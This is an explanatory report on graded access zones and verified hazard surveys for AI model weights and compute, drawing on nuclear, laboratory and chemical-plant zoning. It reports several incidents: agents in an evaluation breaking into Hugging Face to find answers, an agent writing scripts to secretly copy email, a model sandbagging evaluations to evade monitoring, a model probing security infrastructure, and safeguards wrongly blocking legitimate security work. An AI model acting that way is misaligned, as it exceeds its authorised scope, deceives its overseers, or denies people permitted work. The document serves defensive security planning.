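# Graded access zones and verified hazard surveys for restricted compute and model weights

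## Weights, compute and the reasons for grading access

Graded access control limits who and what can reach an AI model, or the machines that run it, and the limits tighten as the possible harm grows. Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and chemical works have long operated this way. AI developers adopted the practice more recently, and the newest cases mostly concern models that can break into well-defended computer systems.

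On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that it had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the release because the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in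 the wrong hands.

### What weights and compute are

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. During training, the developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The finished numbers are the model weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of parameters that represent what the model knows. For the most capable models, the file runs to terabytes, according to RAND (2024), the American research organisation that wrote a widely used set of security standards for weights. A few terabytes fit on a drive that a person can carry in a pocket.

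Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the figures are dated, but the gap between training and running costs is still why a thief would rather copy weights than train a model. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and notes that a thief might infer it from them.

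Once someone copies a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on private hardware, out of the developer's sight, and can remove the safeguards trained into it. RAND leaves published models out of its scope because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another.

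Two things make it possible to restrict access before that point. A file of several terabytes takes time to move, which gives the owner a chance to notice the transfer. Most users need only the model's answers, so the developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send questions through an interface.

Compute is also worth restricting. It means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a year's work by one specialised chip. Chips sit in a building and draw power, an inspector can count them, and their owner can switch them off. While a chip is running one job, other jobs have to wait for it.

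A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out and cannot undo the copying. Theft of compute leaves the owner with less of it and with the bill, but the owner can usually get hijacked chips back. Stolen weights still need chips to run on, but at half a cent per thousand tokens, a shortage of chips will not stop someone who wants a few thousand answers, though it would hinder someone who wants to run the model at scale.

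### Theft, misuse and unauthorised action

The controls on weights and compute address three dangers, and a barrier that works against one of them may do nothing against another.

Theft is the oldest reason for grading access. An outsider, or an insider working for one, copies the weights or takes over the machines. States are the most capable thieves. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stood at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels of protection, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3, so the reported grade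 is somewhat uncertain. Specialists take the threat seriously. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should do first, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security.

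People with valid accounts can misuse a model without breaking into anything. CBS News describes a case in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do partly because Claude runs only on systems that the company oversees. Developers can guard against this kind of misuse by vetting people before they get access and monitoring what they do with it, but not by locking the server room.

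Unauthorised action is the newest danger, and it comes from the AI system itself. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, goes beyond the limits its operators set, without any malicious user. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts the best-known case, in which agents that OpenAI was running through a difficult cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers. The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own compute.

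A smaller case followed on 18 November, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context (the text it works from) was reset. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that a model reads), which would mean that one safety measure created a hazard another had to catch.

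Unauthorised action by an AI agent is particularly difficult to guard against with a boundary, because a boundary designed to stop thieves assumes that whatever is already inside can be trusted, and the agent is already inside. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* that the danger exists during development as well as after release, so controls that begin at release come too late. Unauthorised action can also combine with theft, since an AI system could carry out the theft itself. Gekker and colleagues include a provable safeguard against this kind of unauthorised exfiltration among their priorities.

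### Zones, classifications and surveys

Most of the vocabulary for grading access comes from older hazardous industries. A hazard classification is the category an operator gives to a model, a cluster or a material according to the harm it could do if someone misused it, stole it or lost control of it. A zone is a physical or network area with a defined boundary and its own conditions of entry and exit. For weights, the exit conditions matter at least as much as the entry conditions, because the loss happens when the file leaves the zone.

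Under the graded approach, controls become stricter as the hazard increases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for radiation work, argues in *Applying the graded approach* that because resources are often limited, regulators should use them in proportion to the risk. It adds that grading improves safety, presumably to answer the suspicion that grading means relaxing the rules.

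A hazard survey examines what a zone contains, how dangerous it is and whether its barriers work. One of the two kinds is the assumed survey, which takes its result from records, design documents or a supplier's statement, with no fresh check. Suppose a crew has to climb into an empty storage tank to repair it, and the foreman concludes that the air is safe because the paperwork shows that another crew drained the tank on Monday, washed it out and left the fans running overnight. That conclusion may well be correct, but sludge can keep giving off vapour and rusting steel uses up oxygen, and neither process appears in the paperwork.

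Before anyone enters an enclosed space, someone lowers a gas meter through the hatch, measures oxygen, flammable vapour and toxic gas at several depths, and records the readings, the time and the meter's margin of error. This is a verified survey, a result obtained by measurement, count or test, with its error stated and its evidence kept. The result applies only to the air at that time, so the crew should measure again if work stops for lunch.

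In a data centre, too, an assumed survey relies on a network diagram that shows no route from the zone to the internet. For a verified survey, an engineer inside the zone tries to send data out and records what gets through. The agents that reached Hugging Face had got out of a test environment, so anyone who had inferred from its design that it was isolated would have been wrong.

Unlike air, a model may be able to distort its own measurement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a low score on a test of dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a low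 reading on a gas meter, and a verified survey of a model should include the possibility of deliberate underperformance in its stated error.

### Why one rule for everything fails

A single strict rule for every model would be expensive, although it would need no ratings and leave no argument about who belongs in which category. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing load during development. That increase may be easy to justify for a model that can attack hardened systems, but it brings almost no benefit for one that sorts invoices. Gekker and colleagues call for public money for some security measures because individual companies cannot justify them commercially even for their most valuable systems, so no company will pay for such measures across every model it owns.

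Strict controls also slow work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back its large frontier training run until 28 August. It warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no evident link to cybersecurity. Such disruption is reasonable for one model at the Critical level, but it is a poor default for a whole research programme.

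Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the clearest measurement of what honest users lose under a strict rule. OpenAI gave several versions of its models requests from advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the less restricted model for defenders, responded to 95% of them, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. Limiting everyone to the standard model would deny professional security testers nearly all of this help, but opening the cyber model to everyone would also make it available to criminals. The percentages don't measure how useful the responses were.

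People blocked by a rule look for another way. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it tried advanced closed models, including Claude, but the safeguards wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company then turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The workaround was harmless in this case, even admirable, but it moved sensitive work onto tools that no developer oversees, which is the opposite of what the safeguards were for.

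A single lax rule fails faster than a single strict one. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests probed for models, tried stolen access keys or looked for exposed configuration files. One operator sent complete instructions for an attack agent that would find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, running for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Its targets included model servers that their owners had left open by default. The experiment shows that strangers constantly look for unguarded models and know how to use them, but it cannot show how often such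 attacks succeed, because a decoy has no real victims.

A careful company can also be lax in some of its work. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the evaluation ran without protections that OpenAI already applied to those products. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* claims more broadly that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of agents exceeding their scope.

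One objection to grading access is that it depends on somebody rating the hazard correctly. The IAEA concedes that regulatory staff may lack the experience at first and that a more systematic model needs historical data on radiation doses. For AI, there are only a few years of incidents to draw on. Another objection is that ratings can mislead. The July break-in did not involve Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so whatever carried it out had a lower rating or none. Ability alone is evidently an incomplete guide to hazard. In a later OpenAI test built on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get at the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

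These objections are reasons to rate carefully, rather than reasons to adopt a uniform rule. Whoever writes a uniform rule must still decide how strict to make it, using the same limited data, and any mistake then applies to everything. RAND sensibly suggests giving potentially risky models the stronger protection until someone has assessed them. Grading also allows for a bottom grade with no restrictions. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need capable tools. A graded system can allow open weights for many models and still restrict access to a few.

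OpenAI's written policies already grade controls this way. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For Astra, this meant stricter isolation and encrypting checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, assigns sandboxed environments to research, close monitoring to internal use and protection against misuse to public release.

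### The order of work

An operator should begin by rating each model and cluster, because the rating determines how strict every later decision is. The operator then lays out the zones, deciding which systems go together, where the boundary runs and what may cross it. Only then can the operator decide which staff, software and AI agents to admit, and on what conditions. A survey then checks by measurement whether the zone matches its records. Revalidation repeats the hazard analysis on a fixed date or after a change, such as new training or a new tool for an agent. If it changes the rating, the operator may have to return to the first step. The last step is an audit, which someone other than the operator should do.

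## How nuclear plants, laboratories and chemical works set their zones

Older industries draw their zones by four properties of a hazard. Radiation safety staff measure how strong the radiation field is. Guards of nuclear material go by how much of it there is and how easily a thief could make a bomb from it. Chemical engineers estimate how often flammable gas will be in the air, and biologists consider the organism and the work planned with it. Only some of these properties have a counterpart in model weights or compute, so anyone borrowing a method needs to know which property it relies on.

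### Measured radiation

The United States sorts radiation areas by the dose a person could receive there in one hour. *General Provisions* (1991), in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines these areas, and later sections of the same part, 10 CFR Part 20, set the access rules. The regulations give most doses in sieverts (here in thousandths, mSv) and very high doses in grays, a unit of absorbed energy.

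| Area | Possible dose in one hour | Distance from the source or shielding surface | Control at the entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation area | More than 0.05 mSv | 30 cm | Warning sign |
| High radiation area | More than 1 mSv | 30 cm | Automatic reduction of the radiation, an alarm, or a lock |
| Very high radiation area | More than 5 gray | 1 m | As above, with additional measures against entry |

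The legal dose limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year. A visitor would reach it in 20 hours at the lowest dose rate that qualifies as a radiation area, and in one hour at the lowest that qualifies as a high radiation area. A whole-body dose of 5 gray is often fatal.

eCFR's *Control of access to high radiation areas* lets the operator choose among the three controls for each entrance. The alarm has to alert both the person entering and the supervisor, and the lock has to come with control over each individual entry. Continuous surveillance may replace all three if it can prevent unauthorised entry, which would seem to rule out a camera that only records it. Whatever the operator chooses, people inside must be able to get out. For the top grade, NRC's *Control of access to very high radiation areas* asks for additional measures to keep people from entering without permission or by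 accident, and leaves their design to the operator. The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear work.

eCFR requires some irradiators, machines that expose goods to intense radioactive sources, to have an independent backup system in case the door fails to keep people out. If someone enters while the sources are exposed, the system must detect the entry, return the sources to their shielding and sound an alarm that also alerts another trained person on site.

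For gamma rays from a small source, the threshold for a very high radiation area is some 55,000 times the threshold for a high radiation area. The very high threshold is 5 gray an hour at one metre, and the high threshold is measured at 30 centimetres. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so 5 gray an hour at one metre is about 55 at 30 centimetres. Plants add their own grades in between. *Survey of International Rules and Practices* (Schieber, Croüail and colleagues, 2013) found that the Cook nuclear plant in Michigan had added a locked high radiation area starting at 9 mSv an hour. Every entrance to it had its own lock and key, and the plant did not accept an electronic lock alone. Cook also started its high radiation areas at 0.9 mSv an hour rather than the legal 1 mSv, presumably to allow for meter error.

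Thresholds alone give an operator no reason to reduce a hazard that is already within its band. For 50 years, US operators have therefore also had to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this requirement and leaving the limits unchanged. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the agency argues that the requirement led to subjective enforcement and to spending with no meaningful safety benefit. The NRC would replace it with a "graded approach" that requires measures such as training and dose monitoring once expected doses pass set percentages of the limits.

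WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who warns that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases. The NRC replies that operators will keep doses low anyway, because restricted access and extra surveys make work in high-radiation areas slow and expensive. That argument applies to any graded system, but an owner can avoid the expense of strict zones either by reducing the hazard or by rating it too low.

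### Quantity and attractiveness

Radiation areas limit people's exposure, but nuclear security also has to prevent theft. Radiation levels are a poor guide to that risk, because fresh plutonium that a thief could carry away may give off only modest radiation. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection categorize material by quantity instead. Unirradiated plutonium falls into Category I from 2 kg upward, Category II between 500 g and 2 kg, and Category III from 500 g down to 15 g. Uranium enriched to 20% or more enters Category I at 5 kg of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 10% never rises above Category III in any quantity, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further.

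The last rule accounts for attractiveness, meaning how easily a thief could turn the material into a weapon. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has traditionally graded attractiveness separately, so plutonium metal reaches Category I at 2 kg, while plutonium oxide, which needs chemical processing first, reaches it at 6 kg. The IAEA also lets a state lower some spent fuel by one category while the fuel gives off more than 1 gray an hour at one metre, because that much radiation would badly injure anyone who tried to carry it off unshielded.

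The zones are nested. Operators keep Category III material in at least a limited access area, where they control who enters. Category II material goes in a protected area within that, behind a physical barrier with intrusion detection. Category I material goes in an inner area within the protected area, where guards search people, vehicles and packages both entering and leaving. A thief has to cross every boundary on the way in and again on the way out, and could be caught at any crossing. Operators also need to know how much material is in each area, which they track through nuclear material accounting.

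### Likelihood

Petrol in a refinery pipe will not explode unless its vapour escapes and mixes with air where there is a spark, so a refinery cannot set its zones by quantity alone. European Directive 1999/92/EC therefore divides workplaces into zones by how often an explosive mixture of gas and air is present. In Zone 0 the mixture is present continuously, frequently or for long periods, as in the space above the liquid in a petrol tank. In Zone 1 it is likely to form occasionally in normal operation, perhaps around a vent. In Zone 2 it is unlikely to form in normal operation and would last only briefly, as around a pipe joint that leaks when a seal fails. A common rule of thumb is that the mixture is present for more than 1,000 hours a year in Zone 0, between 10 and 1,000 in Zone 1, and less than 10 in Zone 2.

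The zone then determines which equipment may go in. An electrical device for Zone 0 has to remain safe even after two independent faults, while one for Zone 2 only has to be safe in normal use. The zone number does not reflect how many people an explosion would kill, so the operator has to consider that separately.

### Agent and procedure

Quantity is a poor measure of a living organism's hazard, since a few cells can multiply to fill a flask. Biologists instead use two scales. Risk groups rank organisms by how severe a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's rooms, equipment and working practices.

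The US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* defines four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate hazard. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, so the laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors and draws its air inward. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, often those with no vaccine or treatment. People there handle the agents in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply, and they shower before leaving.

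Risk groups and biosafety levels often agree, but a laboratory cannot determine one from the other. The US National Institutes of Health places HIV in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories routinely test blood for it at Level 2, because the virus does not spread through the air and the samples are small. Growing the same virus in large volumes calls for Level 3. Since 2020, the World Health Organization has likewise asked laboratories, in its laboratory manual, to start by assessing the planned work rather than with a fixed level.

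### Rating the hazard before counting the safeguards

DOE, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, also grades whole facilities. An accident at a Hazard Category 1 facility could have significant consequences beyond the site. At a Category 2 facility, significant consequences could extend across the site, and at a Category 3 facility they would be limited to the area near the accident. Analysts start by comparing the facility's inventory of each radioactive isotope with a table of threshold quantities. They may adjust the result for the material's form, its location and how easily it would disperse, but not for filters, sprinklers or anything else designed to prevent or limit a release.

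Analysts rate a building's hazard before counting safeguards such as filters, because the category determines how thoroughly the operator must prove those safeguards. If they counted the filters, a building with good ones would land in a low category, which requires less analysis and less rigorous upkeep of safety equipment. The filters would then lose the inspections that justified relying on them. Explosion zoning, by contrast, does count ventilation, which can shrink a zone or make it less severe, so a chemical works has to treat a failed fan as a change of zone.

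The same reasoning helps when there is no building to measure. *Methodology for evaluating controlled area subdivision during conceptual design phase* (Murata, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) considers a base for nuclear-powered ships. Designers would normally copy the zones of a similar facility, but navies keep theirs secret, so the paper proposes modelling a worst-case accident with no mitigation. The designers set the starting conditions, choose the event that begins the accident, list the radioactive materials present, estimate how much of each would escape, and calculate the resulting doses to workers and the public. They map those doses, along with the results of other accident scenarios, onto the floor plan and divide it into zones according to the dose and the time people would spend in each area.

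A worst-case estimate is cautious only if the inventory is right and the designers have thought of the worst accident. The paper describes the procedure but does not test it on a finished building, so it does not show how far the predicted zones would differ from measured ones.

### How countries draw the same line differently

The six European countries in Schieber and colleagues' survey start from the annual dose when setting zones, while the United States starts from the hourly dose rate. An area becomes controlled if someone working there could exceed a set fraction of the annual dose limit. This threshold was 6 mSv a year in Belgium, Britain, Finland, Spain and Sweden, and 1 mSv in Switzerland. Most of the countries also had a less restricted supervised area for doses below the threshold. Staff usually estimated the annual dose cautiously, assuming the highest dose rate and a worker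 present for about 2,000 hours a year.

The survey found very little uniformity. At Ringhals in Sweden, a red area began at 1 mSv an hour, while in the British HPR1000 reactor design, which Murata and colleagues describe, it begins at 100 mSv an hour. The table combines figures from the two papers and gives the smaller ones in microsieverts (µSv, thousandths of a millisievert).

| Rule or facility | Controls begin above | Most restricted area begins above |
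|---|---|---|
| US regulations | 50 µSv an hour at 30 cm | 5 gray an hour at 1 m |
| Sizewell nuclear plant, Britain | 3 µSv an hour | 0.5 mSv an hour |
| HPR1000 design, Britain | 2.5 µSv an hour | 100 mSv an hour |
| Almaraz nuclear plant, Spain | 3 µSv an hour | 100 mSv an hour |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | 3 µSv an hour at permanent workplaces | 100 mSv an hour |
| KEK, a particle physics laboratory in Japan | 1.5 µSv an hour | 100 mSv an hour |

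Radiation is the same in Spain as in Sweden, so these differences reflect choices about how many grades to have and what each should require. CERN also considers occupancy, so a place where people spend less than a fifth of their working time can have five times the dose rate of a permanent workplace before it becomes a controlled area.

Countries also differ in how they combine hazards. Nuclear plants in Spain and Finland set each zone by the worst of three hazards: dose rate, contaminated surfaces and contaminated air. Britain, Sweden and Switzerland grade radiation and contamination separately, so the sign on a British door might read R3-C3, with R for radiation and C for contamination. A single grade is easier to remember, but separate grades let a worker see whether to bring a mask. Separate grades seem better for AI, because a barrier against theft may do nothing to prevent misuse.

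A threshold can also stay in use after the limit behind it has changed, which periodic revalidation is meant to catch. Britain's guidance set the line for a controlled area at 7.5 µSv an hour when the annual limit for workers was 50 mSv, because three tenths of 50 mSv, spread over 2,000 hours, is 7.5 µSv an hour. The limit later fell to 20 mSv, for which the same calculation gives 3 µSv an hour, but the old figure stayed in the guidance, and Murata and colleagues still list it in 2025. A room at 5 µSv an hour is below the 7.5 µSv line, but a full-time worker there would receive 10 mSv a year, well over the 6 mSv that is three tenths of the new limit. The guidance did advise operators to consider controlling full-time workplaces above 3 µSv an hour, but operators who stopped reading at the 7.5 µSv figure would miss that advice.

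### One room classified twice

A case in Schieber and colleagues' full report shows how measurements can differ from predictions. The room contains a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. Suppose that before construction the designers predict an even 2 µSv an hour throughout the room and assume 2,000 hours of work a year. This prediction, invented for the example, gives 4 mSv a year, which is between the British thresholds of 1 and 6 mSv, so the drawings show a supervised area.

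In this case, once the room is in use, a meter reads up to 10 µSv an hour in the walkway and 100 µSv an hour at the front panel of the glove box. A worker reaches 6 mSv after 600 hours at the lower rate and after 60 hours at the higher one. In the British analysis, the higher rate counts for the whole room, so the room becomes a controlled area if anyone could spend more than 60 hours a year there. If the meter might read 20% low, the true rate could be 125 µSv an hour, and the safe threshold falls to 48 hours. The designers had averaged the dose rate across the room, which hid the higher rate at the glove box, where people stand.

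The operator can respond by putting a barrier or shielding around the glove box to keep passers-by away from the panel. If the highest dose rate in the walkway falls below 0.5 µSv an hour, even 2,000 hours there gives less than 1 mSv, so the walkway would need no designation on dose alone. In the British analysis, however, it remains supervised unless the operator can show that the glove box cannot rupture. A meter can't detect a leak that hasn't happened yet, so a complete survey also includes an analysis of what could go wrong.

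### What carries over to weights and compute

A radiation survey works because a meter can detect the hazard. Model weights emit nothing, and a drive that holds them looks and weighs the same as one that holds harmless files. Unlike radiation, they are no less hazardous at a distance. The nearest equivalent to a dose rate is the rate at which data leaves the zone. Multiplying it by time gives the amount that has escaped, just as multiplying a dose rate by time gives a dose. An operator can measure that rate, but only on the routes it knows about.

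Quantity is a poor measure of the hazard from model weights. Dividing 4 kg of plutonium among three well-separated stores leaves three smaller hazards, each below Category I, but putting a copy of the same weights in three rooms creates three full hazards, because each copy is complete. Unlike many radioactive sources, which weaken as they decay, a file will run in ten years exactly as it does today. Attractiveness applies better to weights, because an encrypted copy without its key resembles material that needs a great deal of processing before use. Such a copy can reasonably sit in a less restricted zone than the same file unencrypted in a server's memory, provided that the key is kept elsewhere.

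Compute is more like nuclear material than model weights are, because more chips mean more capability and chips can't be copied like files. Quantity thresholds and nested areas therefore make sense for a cluster. The comparison is imperfect, since chips do no harm unless they run something dangerous.

A data centre could grade its areas as explosion zones are graded, by how often the hazard is present, which here means unencrypted weights. A server that answers customers' questions holds them all day, a maintenance machine perhaps once a month, and a backup store only if something has gone wrong. The weakness of this approach is that a thief, unlike gas, looks for the least guarded door. A place where the weights appear for ten hours a year may therefore rate as a minor risk by refinery standards and still be a thief's best opportunity.

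Zones for model weights also differ from radiation areas because they must stop the weights from leaving. People must always be able to leave a radiation area, and data centre staff must be able to get out in a fire. The searches at the exit of a nuclear inner area are therefore a better guide for protecting weights than the lock on a high radiation area. The irradiator rule has a plausible counterpart in a server that erases its decryption keys when someone opens the case.

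Biosafety is the closest analogy for models, partly because microbes, like models, can be multiplied from a single stolen sample. More importantly, biosafety rates the organism separately from the work done with it. A model's capability resembles a risk group, and the safeguards for a particular use resemble a biosafety level. The same model might need stricter isolation when researchers give it attack tools than when it summarises documents. However, the harm a model does depends heavily on who is using it, whereas a gamma source delivers the same dose whoever is using it. Zones for AI therefore have to take account of the user's purpose, unlike radiation zones.

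DOE's order of work applies to AI models almost unchanged. An assessor first rates the model with its refusals and monitoring switched off, and the rating then determines how much proof the safeguards need.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Many researchers object to nuclear comparisons altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the published criticism. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Critics particularly object to proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, because the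 IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and inspectors can track uranium more easily than software.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry and deterrence, includes examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. In much of the work she reviews, authors reject copying any one institution wholesale and borrow particular methods instead. Some want developers to show in advance that a risk stays below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do. Others borrow the logic of controlling scarce inputs and apply it to chips.

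The reply is persuasive for working methods, but the review is weaker evidence that the comparison succeeds. Hatz included only works that used the nuclear domain to make recommendations for AI, which leaves out most people who think it offers no useful lessons. Much of the literature also concerns arms races, treaties and international agencies, with little on the physical layout of a site. Many of the objections also concern international relations. Disagreement between governments is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but it does not prevent a company from rating a model's hazard before counting its safeguards or from searching what leaves a server room.

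The objection about detection does apply to server rooms. Sastry and colleagues, whose work on controlling chips Hatz reviews, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also concede that the release of trained weights, which could undermine controls on hardware, has no direct nuclear parallel. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful about verification. He argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear arms control has already handled, if they concentrate on chips and develop the technical methods in time.

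## Rating the hazard of a model or a computing cluster

The operator bases the zones, the entry conditions and the surveys on the hazard rating, so a mistake in the rating carries over to all three.

### The rating procedure

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Stolen weights are a hazard, and an attack on a hospital network with the stolen model is a hazardous event. The likelihood of that attack depends on the attackers and the defences, so it is considered later, as part of risk.

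An assessor begins by listing the assets. The list should include more than released models, because a checkpoint from late in training, a test version that no longer refuses anything, or a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers could be just as useful to a thief. It should also include backups, decryption keys and the clusters themselves. OpenAI extends its rules to agents that only its own staff use. It also reassesses a model if a major change, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further), makes the old assessment inapplicable.

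For each asset, the assessor writes down the worst credible harm, which must have a particular kind of attacker, a budget and a sequence of steps that an expert can criticise. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity in a standard assessment would appear to be infinite. Without the credibility requirement, every large model would then get the top rating, and the ratings would no longer help anyone decide what to protect first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that only Meta and xAI, out of twelve AI companies, had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

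OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The measurability requirement is partly why OpenAI puts help with nuclear weapons in a less closely watched group, since nobody can study it fully outside classified work. An operator should keep such dangers on the list and leave their rating open, so that nobody assumes an unmeasured danger is a small one.

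The assessor then rates the asset without its safeguards, as DOE does with buildings. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools and the highest settings. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since outsiders could do the same after the release.

The last entry in the record is the uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of it to gaps in knowledge. AI has little accident history, outside researchers often cannot examine the weights, and developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to parts that someone designed. Repeating the same test reduces random error but doesn't fill those gaps. The record should therefore state which tests the team ran, how much effort it put into them, whether any test was too easy, and which result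 would change the rating.

### What capability, compute and cluster size each miss

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do. Anthropic describes its policy as if-then commitments, under which the company adds stricter safeguards if a model passes the threshold. This measure comes closest to the harm itself, but Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is a proxy for hazard and only one input to an estimate of risk. The score leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how they get from a capable model to actual damage. Attackers can improve while the model stays the same, yet ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined made little or no commitment to monitoring such outside changes. Capability scores also come late, because nobody can test a model until training has produced something to test.

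An operator can estimate training compute before the run starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the days booked, and underperformance by the model cannot distort the figure. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. It is below 10^26, where California's SB 53 begins to apply.

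Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in danger, because training compute doesn't reflect what was in the training data. It also doesn't account for improvements in training methods, which get more ability out of each FLOP, or for the extra computation many models now do while answering. The biggest gap is distillation, in which a small model trained on a large model's answers can acquire much of the large one's ability with a tiny fraction of the training.

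Cluster size can be used to rate hazard before any model exists. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required owners to report clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. This threshold identified owners who could train a large model, but it missed those who linked several smaller sites, because it counted only machines in a single data centre. A size threshold also misses most of the danger from theft, since a thief can run a finished model on a few machines.

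Compute and cluster size are more useful for deciding when to test than for setting the hazard rating. A training run that will pass 10^25 FLOP should have a test plan before it starts. A much smaller run also needs one if its model is learning from a dangerous large one.

### Where the companies draw their lines

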